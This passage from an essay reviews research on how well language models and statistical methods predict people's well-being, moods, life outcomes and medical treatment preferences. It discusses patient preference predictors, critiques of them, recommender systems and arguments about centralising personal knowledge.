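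Newer models are not much better at inferring what people are like from their ordinary writing. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave several models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, essays, Reddit posts and other personal writing. The models estimated nine characteristics, among them personality traits, empathy, anxiety and depression, but not life satisfaction. Each model's estimates had an average correlation of between 0.32 and 0.35 with the writers' own reports. A model that Ye and colleagues trained for the purpose reached 0.39, which is still only enough to rank about 63 per cent of pairs of writers correctly.

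These correlations are about as high as those Kosinski and colleagues got for personality in 2013 with Likes and a simple formula. The people and the traits differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the main limit is how much information people's writing contains, not how well a model reads it. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues found something similar in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), where they asked models to fill in a personality questionnaire as a particular person would. Giving the models that person's writing didn't consistently improve the answers, nor did giving them more of it. The models did best with people near the middle of the range.

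### Estimating satisfaction from a list of facts

A housing office knows its tenants' ages, incomes and household sizes, even if it has no essays by them. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested what language models can infer from such facts. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and wrote a short profile of each, including income, health, marital status and how much freedom the person felt. Four models then estimated each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

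Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini were wrong by 1.57 points on average, and Gemma 3 27B by 1.80, with Claude 3.5 Haiku in between. An ordinary regression, which adds up a weighted score for each fact, was wrong by 1.37. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to the satisfaction scores of 80 per cent of the sample, but had given the language models none of those scores.

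Three of the four language models predicted that satisfaction rises steeply with education, but in the survey it barely rises once income and similar factors are held equal. All four models gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom. They also overestimated satisfaction in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya. When the researchers told Claude that satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its estimates for those four countries improved, but its estimates for countries outside the region changed too.

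Pataranutaporn and colleagues think the models rely on how similar things sound rather than on understanding. In one experiment, they showed the models invented research papers linking unicorn voices to high satisfaction and dinosaur companions to low satisfaction. Three models then adjusted their estimates for people who befriended "creatures that speak riddles" according to how close that wording was to each invented finding. This is weak evidence that the models lack understanding, because a person would also have little but the wording to go on. The errors about education and Africa are stronger evidence. The published version, *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, warns against using such estimates in place of people's own reports.

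Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, repeated the exercise with 93,901 people and six models newer than those four, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. This study measured how much the estimates varied between people rather than how accurate each one was. Among people with similar incomes, the models' estimates varied 24 to 60 per cent less than the real answers.

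A good forecaster's predictions should vary somewhat less than people's actual answers. If the correlation between predictions and answers is 0.5, the predictions with the smallest squared errors vary only half as much as the answers, and Powdthavee found that regressions narrowed the range too. But this narrowing means few people get a very low estimate, and the least satisfied people are often the ones a ministry most wants to find. In the 64-country study, both the language models and the regressions made their largest errors about people who rated their lives at 4 or below.

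The newer models did reproduce some broad patterns. In the survey, poor people's satisfaction varies more than rich people's, and all six models showed this even though none had access to the answers. A planner could use the models to guess which groups' averages would be most misleading, and then ask people in those groups.

### Following a mood

Mood changes faster than satisfaction, so researchers need many reports from each person. In *Systematic Evaluation of Auto-Encoding and Large Language Model Representations*, Singh, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025) used a smartphone app to survey 120 American service workers up to three times a day. The workers wrote two or three sentences about how they were feeling and rated their mood, stress and craving for alcohol. They did this in two-week periods spread over two years, producing 10,108 entries. The best models had an average correlation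 of 0.39 when estimating passing states from a single entry, and 0.48 when estimating lasting traits.

If researchers train such a model on a worker's Monday entry and test it on her Tuesday entry, it may do well because it has learned her writing style and usual mood, which wouldn't help it with new people. Singh and colleagues say they balanced their ten test groups so that each had a similar range of scores, but they do not say they kept all of a worker's entries in the same group. Their test of the language model Llama 3 8B, without any training on these workers, is a better guide to how well a model would do with new people. Its correlation for passing states was 0.28, which ranks 59 per cent of pairs correctly. When the researchers trained a formula on the same model's representation of the text, the correlation was 0.34.

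A high correlation might not mean that a model can track changes in one person's mood. In this group, lasting differences between workers accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in how pleasant their moods were. A model that knew each worker's usual mood, but nothing about the day, would still correlate at about 0.54 (√0.295) with the daily ratings. An officer could use it to see which tenants are generally cheerful, but not whether the widow was having a bad week. To test whether a model can detect such changes, researchers need to compare its estimates for the same person on different days.

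### Predicting what happens to people

Some researchers have tried to predict life events instead of questionnaire answers. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 American families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries accounted for about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and far less of the variation in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly more accurate than a simple formula with four predictors.

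Salganik has since worked on a much larger project in the Netherlands. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026) turned official records on 6 million people into written summaries called "books of life". They trained a language model, Cruijff, on these summaries to predict who would have a child. Its predictions were more accurate than a simple demographic benchmark, and they improved further when the researchers added a conventional model's predictions to each book. So Cruijff had not been using all the predictive information in the records.

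More data and better models may close some of this gap, but part of it probably comes from facts nobody records. A register can show that a couple married two years ago and bought a three-bedroom house, but not that they have been trying for a baby since spring, or that one of them has privately decided against it. The couple could tell a researcher these things. Other causes, such as an accident or a landlord's decision to sell, are events the family couldn't foresee either.

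### How far personality accounts for satisfaction

Life satisfaction looks far more predictable in research that uses personality ratings. Mõttus, Realo and colleagues (2024), in *Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits*, studied 20,886 Estonian speakers and two smaller groups who answered in Russian and English. Each participant rated their own personality and satisfaction, and someone who knew them well also rated both. From 136 personality questions, the researchers predicted satisfaction with an accuracy of 0.88, enough to rank 84 per cent of pairs of people correctly. Three questions, about often feeling misunderstood, finding nothing exciting and putting off decisions, were enough for an accuracy of 0.81.

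These figures include a correction. Predictions from one person's personality ratings correlated at only about 0.46 with the other person's rating of satisfaction. Part of the reason is that the two raters often disagreed even about the same trait. To estimate what the correlation would be with perfect measurements, the researchers divided by the average agreement between raters, which their figures imply was about 0.52:

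0.46 / 0.52 ≈ 0.88.

The corrected figure is the right one for asking how closely satisfaction and personality are related, but it assumes perfect measurements, which nobody has. An officer with one friend's description of each tenant would have to rely on the uncorrected 0.46, and would correctly rank about 65 per cent of pairs of tenants by satisfaction.

Studies that rely on a single questionnaire need no such correction. Replication Index's *Nuisances in personality and wellbeing research* (2024) estimates that in these studies personality accounts for a third to a half of the variation in life satisfaction, mainly through cheerfulness and a tendency to feel depressed. But some of that may come from how people use rating scales. A woman who dislikes giving low marks will rate both her temperament and her life highly.

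Hobbs and Ong tested this with 1,044 written answers to the question about making life go well. They used a model that scored how far each answer was about thriving, struggling or suffering, rather than one trained on questionnaires. Personality predicted the questionnaire measures of well-being much better than it predicted this written measure. Income, marriage, health and similar circumstances were about as closely related to the written measure as to the others, so personality no longer predicted well-being better than circumstances did when the written measure was used. The written measure is rough, since its scores agreed only modestly with human readers' scores, and a question about what people *do* may lead them to write about exercise and diet.

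Mõttus and colleagues largely avoid the problem of scales, because a participant's habits in filling in forms can't affect what a friend writes. Overlap in meaning is harder to rule out. They removed the questions closest to asking about satisfaction directly, but "find that nothing excites me" is still partly a report on how someone's life is going. A close match between satisfaction and personality also doesn't show that circumstances are unimportant. A cheerful widow may be more satisfied than a gloomy one in any flat, and still be worse off without her friend. Mõttus and colleagues say that traits and circumstances influence each other over many years, and that the match would probably be weaker among people in a war zone.

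### When the target is a self-report

Researchers judge most of these models by how well their predictions match what people say about themselves. This is a weakness because, as Hobbs and Ong point out, a model trained on questionnaire answers can reproduce the biases in those answers. If the model fitted perfectly, its predictions would be identical to the answers.

When a model correctly predicts how people rate their lives, it shows that their answers are predictable, but it doesn't show that the answers are true. The tenant who got used to mould now gives his cold flat nine out of ten. If a model predicts nine, the researchers will count it as right. If another model uses his heating records and visits to the doctor to predict six, they will count it as wrong, even if six better describes how his life is going. The same problem would arise with the women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh.

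Training on thousands of people's answers largely cancels out temporary influences, such as a sunny afternoon or a recent row with a son. A prediction could therefore be a better guide to someone's usual satisfaction than the answer she gives on a bad day. But training doesn't remove errors that similar people share. If most tenants in damp flats have learned to expect little, the formula will underestimate the harm damp does.

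Defenders of these models can reply that researchers have other checks, such as asking people who know the person, as Mõttus and colleagues did. A daughter who thinks her mother is lonelier than she admits gives researchers evidence that is missing from the mother's questionnaire. But much of what relatives know about someone's feelings comes from what that person tells them, and relatives who have lived in the same damp flats may have lowered their expectations too.

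Researchers have also checked these measures against what happened to people later. In Hobbs and Ong's study, participants who scored higher on well-being were less likely to die in the years after the survey, and the written measure predicted this about as well as the questionnaires did. Stallman and Haeffel (2025), in *A paper-and-pencil questionnaire outperforms GPT for measuring cognitive vulnerability to depression*, had 930 people explain why bad things had happened to them, and tried 30 different instructions for getting GPT to score the explanations. Only two of the instructions produced scores that reliably predicted later changes in symptoms of depression, and those scores did no better than an ordinary questionnaire.

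Later outcomes, such as when a person dies, avoid the problem of the contented tenant because low expectations can't distort the record of them. But whoever picks the outcome also decides what counts as doing well. If the housing office trained a model on how long its tenants lived, the model might learn a lot about cold and damp, but it would count the widow's afternoons with her friend only as far as they lengthened her life.

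## Models that predict what a particular person would choose

Suppose the widow has a stroke that leaves her unable to speak, and her doctors have to decide whether to put her on a ventilator. They can't decide on medical grounds alone, because some people would accept months on a machine for a small chance of recovery and others would refuse. The doctors will usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who decides on the patient's behalf. Her daughter would have to choose what her mother would have chosen, even if the daughter would prefer something else. Such decisions are a good test of preference models, which are statistical models or AI systems that predict what a person would choose or approve. The model has to get one person's values right, and knowing how satisfied she is won't be enough.

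### How well relatives do

Because an unconscious patient can't say whether a surrogate chose correctly, researchers study people who can still decide for themselves. They ask these people what they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma, and separately ask their surrogates to guess the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs and found that surrogates guessed correctly 68 per cent of the time.

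Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than next of kin, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either. Tacit knowledge might explain this, since patients can't pass on what they can't put into words. But a mother may have said only that she didn't want to be a burden, which doesn't settle whether to use a ventilator, or her daughter may have guessed that her mother's wishes matched her own.

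A year later, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates with a rule that used no information about the patient's character or history. The rule, based on surveys of Americans, predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise don't. In the scenarios where the researchers could apply it, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because many of these scenarios were easier.

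On average, then, surrogates who had known a person for years predicted her choices no more accurately than a rule based on what most Americans want. But people's wishes differ. The rule was wrong about more than a fifth of the answers, and it will always be wrong about someone who wants to be kept alive in a permanent coma. Her daughter might know she wants this, so it can still be useful to ask a surrogate even if surrogates as a group do no better than the rule.

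### Predicting from people like the patient

A more refined rule could take account of who the patient is. In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a "patient preference predictor" built from a large survey. A representative sample of adults would answer 110 to 130 questions about themselves, their goals for medical care and the treatments they would want. The survey would describe how burdensome each imagined treatment was, how the patient might end up, how likely that was and how long it would last. Statisticians would then work out how answers vary with factors such as age, religion, education and experience of hospitals. A doctor treating a 57-year-old, university-educated woman with a severe head injury could look up what similar women had said they would want.

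Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first version that uses machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and the third added more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best model's accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

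Critics object that predicting a patient's choice from other people's answers ignores the patient's own reasons. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares it to sentencing an offender partly by the reoffending rate of people of the same race. This objection is mainly about how to treat people. The answers of similar patients are evidence of what this patient would choose, and may be the only evidence the doctor has. But if 80 per cent of women like the widow would refuse a ventilator, he still doesn't know whether she would.

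### Predicting from the patient's own choices

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting a patient's choices by fine-tuning a large language model (training it further) on text by or about her. The text could include her emails and medical records, her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, or what her relatives say about her. The paper also suggests choice experiments, in which she would decide between options that each have some advantage. These are meant to reveal values that people may be unable to report because they aren't conscious of them.

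A simple example shows how that could work. Suppose that a treatment's value to the widow, *V*, depends only on how many months of life it adds and how many months she has to spend in hospital:

*V* = months of life added − *k* × months in hospital.

She says she would accept a month in hospital for six extra months of life, but not for two. So *k* lies between 2 and 6. Asking her about four months would narrow the range further. She may never have thought about how many months of life a month in hospital is worth to her, but a researcher can estimate it from choices she finds easy to make.

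Real people aren't perfectly consistent, so researchers often assume that a better option only raises the chance that someone will take it:

chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(−*V*)),

with *V* in suitable units. If *V* is 1.4, she accepts about 80 per cent of the time. Even somebody who knew her values exactly would then be wrong about one such choice in five.

Choices might also reveal more about a person's priorities than ratings do. Rohrer and Schmukle couldn't predict people's satisfaction any better by asking how much each area of life mattered to them, perhaps because people can't report such priorities on a scale. If a patient's choices predicted her later decisions better than her ratings of comfort and long life did, that would fit this explanation. But ratings may also predict poorly because nearly everyone rates both as very important.

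### How many choices a model needs

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients. They generated the patients' answers from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given some of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted others. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team applied the idea to 605 synthetic patients choosing between donor kidneys.

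| Earlier choices GPT-4 saw | Cancer treatments: correct | Donor kidneys: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 75.5% |
| 3 | – | 78.2% |
| 5 | 53% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 64% | – |
| 28 | about 70% | – |

Cheng and colleagues report that accuracy on the cancer questions levelled off after about ten choices. Separate experiments with 28 choices suggest that more choices may still have helped a little.

After seeing five of a patient's choices, GPT-4 was right about four in five kidney choices but hardly better than chance at predicting cancer treatments. With kidneys, it was right about three in four after seeing only one choice. One choice can't have told it much about the patient, so most of its success with kidneys was probably due to preferences that nearly all the patients shared, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer.

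Synthetic patients' choices also depend only on the features researchers list. The widow might accept a month in hospital only if her friend could visit, and none of these questions would reveal that.

Language models may not be the best tool for predicting a particular person's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examined people's moral choices about who should receive a kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's choices barely improved their predictions of that person's other choices, but a small neural network fitted to the same 20 was right up to 82 per cent of the time. The choices therefore contained predictive information that the language models failed to use. These were judgements about what is fair to strangers, though, and people might be more or less predictable when their own lives are at stake.

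### A small test with real people

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people in Singapore each train an agent based on GPT-4o to speak for them about resuscitation. The five scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. The agents agreed with their owners 86.7 per cent of the time. That is encouraging, but it is hard to compare with how often relatives predict correctly, because relatives may find these scenarios easier or harder than the ones in earlier studies. Some participants wanted the agent to help them think or to defend their wishes in an argument, and others would let it decide if a human signed off. Six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them, and for people in that position a mediocre model might be better than a stranger's guess.

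### Marchegiani's dilemma

Beatrice Marchegiani thinks personalised predictors can't do what their inventors hope. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Either the patient's records contain evidence of what she would want in this situation, or they don't.
2. If they do, her family and doctors would do better to read that evidence themselves, so the model is unnecessary.
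3. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns it learned from other people, so it is no more personal than a survey.

She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier Alice had told a close friend, in a long and serious conversation, that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A fine-tuned model might correctly predict that she wouldn't want life support, but its answer would leave out when she had talked about it, to whom and how seriously. If Alice had never mentioned the subject, the model would still produce an answer, and her family might wrongly think it was based on something she had said.

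Marchegiani thinks conflicting evidence is the most realistic case. Alice may have spent years repeating her church's teaching that it is a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, but recently confided her doubts to a friend while telling her family what they want to hear. A model that learns from all her messages will tend to repeat what she said most often, whereas a friend who knew about her doubts would understand why the older messages no longer count for much.

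Marchegiani proposes replacing the predictor with a system that searches the patient's messages and shows her family the relevant ones word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. If the system found nothing relevant, the family would know that. The drawback is that it could reveal private matters to her relatives, such as an affair.

Her argument is persuasive for models trained on emails and social media, but less so for a model that has learned from a patient's choices between imagined treatments. The widow said what she would choose for two and six extra months, but not for five. If further questions put her *k* at about 3, her answers would imply that she would accept treatment for five. Neither branch of the dilemma describes this case well, because the evidence comes from her but somebody still has to infer her choice from it.

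In a note, Marchegiani says the dilemma applies here too. If a patient is willing to answer such questions, doctors can read her answers themselves, or she could spend the time writing an advance directive, which sets out the treatments she would want. Reading the answers is enough when the real situation closely resembles one of the questions. Otherwise, the family has to weigh dozens of answers in their heads at a terrible moment. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, the small network's inferences from 20 answers were fairly accurate, so a model might help somewhat here, but a directive might work just as well. Researchers could give one group of patients an hour of such choices and another group an hour to write a directive, then compare how well the model and the directives predict what patients would choose in new situations.

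Part of her objection still holds. Predictions that go from five months to a case with different burdens depend on the assumption that the widow weighs burdens consistently, and that assumption is based on how other people choose. The less the new case resembles her earlier answers, the more the prediction depends on other people's choices. A daughter interpreting an old email does the same thing, but she knows she is guessing. A model's prediction ought to come with a statement to the family of how far it goes beyond the patient's own answers.

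### The defenders' reply

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer earlier critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, and several of their arguments also bear on Marchegiani's dilemma. They say that knowing whether Grandpa would want treatment in a coma is useful even if nobody knows his reasons. They treat the risk that a model will fall back on majority opinion as a technical problem that depends on how engineers train the model and that only experiments can settle.

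They also doubt that advance directives are a realistic alternative. For decades, campaigners have urged people to write them, with limited success, and one review found no evidence that planning ahead makes patients more likely to get care that fits their goals. People writing a directive also can't foresee every situation. They think the fair comparison is with relatives, who also rely on old memories.

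A model could also give reasons, such as an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate. His family could judge how much weight to give it. Marchegiani points out that nobody can trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to a particular message, so the email might not have influenced the prediction. But the email would still be good evidence if it was genuine, and her own search system could find it. A hospital could use both systems and be more suspicious of a prediction when the search finds nothing to support it.

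The project's current direction seems to avoid the worst of her dilemma. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version under development in Singapore that learns from a person's responses to scenarios. The version is supposed to show which values lie behind each suggestion and where those values conflict.

### Simulated people

Language models might also learn about a person from a long conversation. Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, on subjects from childhood to immigration policy. They then had a language model use each transcript to answer a large social survey as that person would. Earp and colleagues report that the model matched people's answers about 85 per cent as well as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later.

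The 85 per cent is relative to how often people repeated their own answers. If they did so 80 per cent of the time, the simulations would have been right about 68 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.80). Earp and colleagues overlook this when they say 85 per cent would be much better than most surrogates. Most of the surrogate studies didn't measure how often patients repeat their answers, so relatives' accuracy of 68 per cent may look worse than it is.

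When Park and colleagues gave the model only each person's demographic details, it did clearly worse than with the interview. So a model can learn something individual from what people say about their lives, even when nobody has asked them the exact question it must answer. That counts against the idea that a model must either quote a person or guess from other people. Marchegiani replies that a model can read a two-hour interview in full but not years of messages, which is a reason to interview patients rather than collect their emails. Other writing may also be a poor substitute, since more of it didn't consistently help the models Di Cursi and colleagues tested.

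### When a choice is the wrong target

Predicting what a patient would choose may be the wrong goal, even if the prediction is perfectly accurate. Earp and colleagues agree with another critic, Schwan, that a model should instead predict which treatment fits the patient's deeper values, which may not be the one she would choose. For example, a man terrified of needles might have refused a drip that would save his life, but they don't think doctors should withhold it once he is unconscious.

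That seems humane, but it changes what counts as a correct prediction. All the tests above compare predictions with what people said they would choose. A model that predicted this man would refuse the drip would pass such a test but fail the standard its designers now accept. To train it to meet that standard, someone would have to decide which of his choices came from his values and which from fear. Rizzo and Whitman's doubts about finding people's true preferences apply here too.

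People's choices also depend on their forecasts of how satisfied they will be. Odermatt and Stutzer found that newly disabled people underestimated how satisfied they would be in five years. A healthy woman who says she would rather die than be paralysed may be making a similar mistake, and a model that predicts her answer perfectly will reproduce that mistake.

Online platforms have a related problem on a far larger scale. Their recommender systems predict what each user will click on or watch, and designers often treat these predictions as what the user wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2022), examines this assumption with a mathematical model. In the model, a user has an impulsive side that chooses whatever is tempting now and a reflective side that cares whether the time was well spent. The platform has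 data only on what the user does, so it can fail him even if its designers sincerely want to make him better off.

Suppose a man enjoys the first five videos in a feed, worth 2 points each to him, then watches 40 more on impulse, each of which makes him half a point worse off through lost sleep. His evening is worth 5 × 2 − 40 × 0.5 = −10 points. With another feed, he would watch eight videos worth 2 points each and go to bed, for a total of 16 points. If a platform uses views to measure his preference, the first feed will rank higher, by 45 to 8.

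Someone may watch more videos because they have become more worthwhile or because they have become harder to stop watching. He may be better off in the first case and worse off in the second, but the records of his viewing can look alike. In Kleinberg and his co-authors' model, a platform can keep increasing the time people spend on it until they suddenly give it up altogether. A company can probably learn more about what someone wants from his deleting the app than from his watching it late at night.

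The model assumes that his reflective side, rather than his impulsive side, is right about what is good for him. This is easy to accept about lost sleep, but it would be harder to accept about a man who thinks on reflection that he should spend every evening improving himself and who rings his friends on impulse.

Sharadin also worries that a system designed only to predict people accurately can succeed by making them more predictable. He compares medical preference predictors to the recommenders on video platforms, which may change their users' tastes. A predictor can't change an unconscious patient's preferences this way, but a healthy person who consults a medical "co-pilot" for ten years may gradually come to value what it predicts she values. Its predictions would then become more accurate even with no new information about her. Researchers could check for this by asking for her own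 answer to each scenario before she sees the system's suggestion, and by comparing changes in her answers over the years with changes in the answers of people who never used it.

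## Whether data can carry what people know about their own good

A medical co-pilot that had advised a woman for ten years would hold far more facts about her than any official could collect by asking. Hayek thought nobody could gather such knowledge about millions of people in one place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI now puts this in doubt, because it can turn local knowledge into data and process far more of it centrally.

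### Headquarters and the café manager

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig imagine a chain of cafés with a headquarters and local managers. A manager knows what her neighbourhood likes to eat, and in their model her ovens are worth nothing to anyone who lacks that knowledge. If nobody else can acquire this knowledge, the firm does best when she owns the ovens and makes the decisions, because she then has more reason to keep learning about her customers. If AI can turn her knowledge into data, headquarters can take over both the knowledge and the ovens, and the firm may gain from coordinating all the cafés from one office.

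They describe several ways this is happening. Software makes old paper records searchable. It picks up tacit skills from records of what experts do, such as transcripts of their conversations or recordings of their eye movements. It also finds patterns nobody knew about, for example in fraudulent payments. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn such things from its till records.

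Headquarters also has to be able to cope with all this information. In the model, central control is sure to be better if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

*λ* is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters coordinates her café with others, and *α* is the share of its uncoordinated value that she could produce on her own. With 100 cafés (*N*) and an *α* of 0.2, a headquarters that can handle only 20 cafés at once (*K*) needs a *λ* above 6.0, while one that can handle all 100 needs one above only 1.2. So faster processing favours the centre even if AI uncovers nothing that people hadn't already written down.

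Some firms needed only simple software to direct local decisions from headquarters. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to the growth of large American retailers since the 1970s, but that growth has many possible causes and began long before today's AI.

The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks the knowledge could just as well move outwards from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he observes that much of a chain's tacit knowledge, for instance about marketing and suppliers, is at headquarters, while local managers often follow a manual. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand herself and do without the chain. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly to many people, not only large firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that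 knowledge can move outwards, but think the centre will still have the advantage where branches depend heavily on each other.

Goldfarb's point applies well to the housing office. If the office can use software to learn about the widow, she can also use it to learn what the office knows about damp and how earlier tenants of her age got on after moving.

### From a firm's output to a person's ends

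Goldfarb doubts that a model of a firm supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Conclusions about what is good for a person are even further removed from such a model, which would need several additions to support them.

One difference is that a business can measure its success. Headquarters can check from its sales whether the software has captured what the manager knew, but there are no equivalent figures for a person's life. Researchers can record what people choose and what they say about themselves, though either can be a poor guide to how well someone is doing. Till records show that a man will buy peppermint ice cream again next week, but not whether he would be better off without it.

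The centre must also be trying to make the person's life go well. In the model, everyone chooses the arrangement that produces the most and then bargains over the proceeds, but the widow has no such bargain with her landlord.

Finally, there have to be gains from coordination. Allocating flats offers such gains, because each move frees a home for somebody else. But hardly anyone outside the widow's staircase has to adjust to how she spends her afternoons, so *λ* is close to 1 and the condition fails however much the office knows about her. On this reasoning, even perfect data would make a much stronger case for central control of how flats are allocated than of how tenants live in them.

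Good data would still matter to anyone who advises her or chooses on her behalf. An office that could pick a different home for each tenant might put more tenants in the right home than they would by choosing for themselves. A single rule for everyone can do that only when *q* is greater than *a*. Whether the office would succeed depends on how much of what tenants know ends up in the data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call human preferences a form of knowledge that machines may always struggle to learn perfectly, especially unusual ones, though they expect people's advantage over machines to shrink.

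### What the data might miss

Some of what people know about their own good never shows in their behaviour. A man has wanted for thirty years to live by the sea. His wife hates the wind, so he has never looked at a house there or mentioned the idea to anyone. His records look just like those of a man who is happy inland.

Somebody could ask him. He might tell an interviewer or a chatbot what he wouldn't tell his wife. If he couldn't put it into words, a researcher could offer him imaginary choices between homes, as the designers of patient predictors propose to do with treatments. These methods deal with most cases, but they require someone to think of the question. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that AI does worst in the "long tail" of rare cases with little or no data, and an odd wish that nobody has thought to ask about is one of these. Until the man mentions such a wish, he knows something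 that no database contains.

Some knowledge of what is good for a person arises only in the situation. A woman sitting with her dying father can tell from his hands and his breathing that he would like her to stop talking. She couldn't have known this in the morning, and it may no longer be true in an hour. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that people still read faces and voices better than machines do, and that decisions that depend on such signs should stay with the person who is there.

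But a device can be there too. Hayek's half-empty ship sailed before the ministry could collect the reports, whereas a phone can send a report in less than a second. Singh and colleagues estimated mood from workers' short messages, and although the estimates were rough, they came from the day in question and better sensors may improve them. The argument therefore shouldn't depend much on delay.

No sensor can record how the widow would feel in a flat where she has never slept, and she doesn't know either, so she has no advantage over the office on this point.

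If Buchanan was right that people form preferences by choosing, a newly retired teacher deciding whether to learn the cello or join the parish council may have no settled preference yet for anyone to find. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how people who study finance similarly form their preferences about investing while they learn how investments work.

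Even if a person has no preference yet, an observer may still be able to predict what she will choose and how she will feel about it. A prediction that is right nine times in ten is useful as long as it doesn't affect the result. But suppose she would take up whichever of two activities her AI assistant recommended, and would be equally glad of either. The assistant could predict both outcomes perfectly and still have no reason to recommend one over the other, because there is no fact about which she prefers. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has treated instructions as a signal of what people value, to be read with other evidence. But *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the spec's warning that a prediction of what a user might eventually decide is not a decision she has already made.

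A measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose the housing office notices that 100 of its tenants use very little heating, and that 80 of them can't afford more. It gives low users priority for warm flats. When other tenants hear about this, 60 who can afford to heat their homes turn the boiler down for a month. The office now has 160 low users, only half of whom are in need.

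The office could look for signs that are harder to fake, such as damp in the walls. It could also reward honesty, which helped when business owners in India rated their peers. A tenant also has little reason to mislead an assistant that works only for her and keeps what she tells it private.

These replies address the problem of lying, but people may also stop sharing. If the widow found out that the office was reading her messages, she might stop telling her daughter about her bad days, which would deprive her of a comfort and the office of its best evidence. An assistant that stays with one person may therefore learn things that a central file never will. Keeping such systems local may have other advantages. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI systems that pool people's beliefs. In the model, systems trained on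 nearby or specialised data improved learning in every environment, while replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one subject.

### Advice from a model with a little personal data

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, has tested whether giving an AI system personal data about people makes its advice better for them. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, who each talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers gave the model personal data about a random selection of the people seeking advice: their demographic details and their answers to questions about their mood, their well-being and the subject they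 had chosen.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal subject said they had followed the advice. The control group had also received advice, because the model tends to give it even about hobbies, and 59.5 per cent of them said they had followed it. Personal data raised the first group's figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, a difference of about one person in 24.

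People whose model had their data also reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than those whose model didn't, by 0.05 on an index that combined ten questionnaires. But they were no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies, with an estimated difference of less than 0.001 (range −0.06 to 0.06). Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal subject felt a little worse than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think the personal data probably offset this rather than bringing any real improvement.

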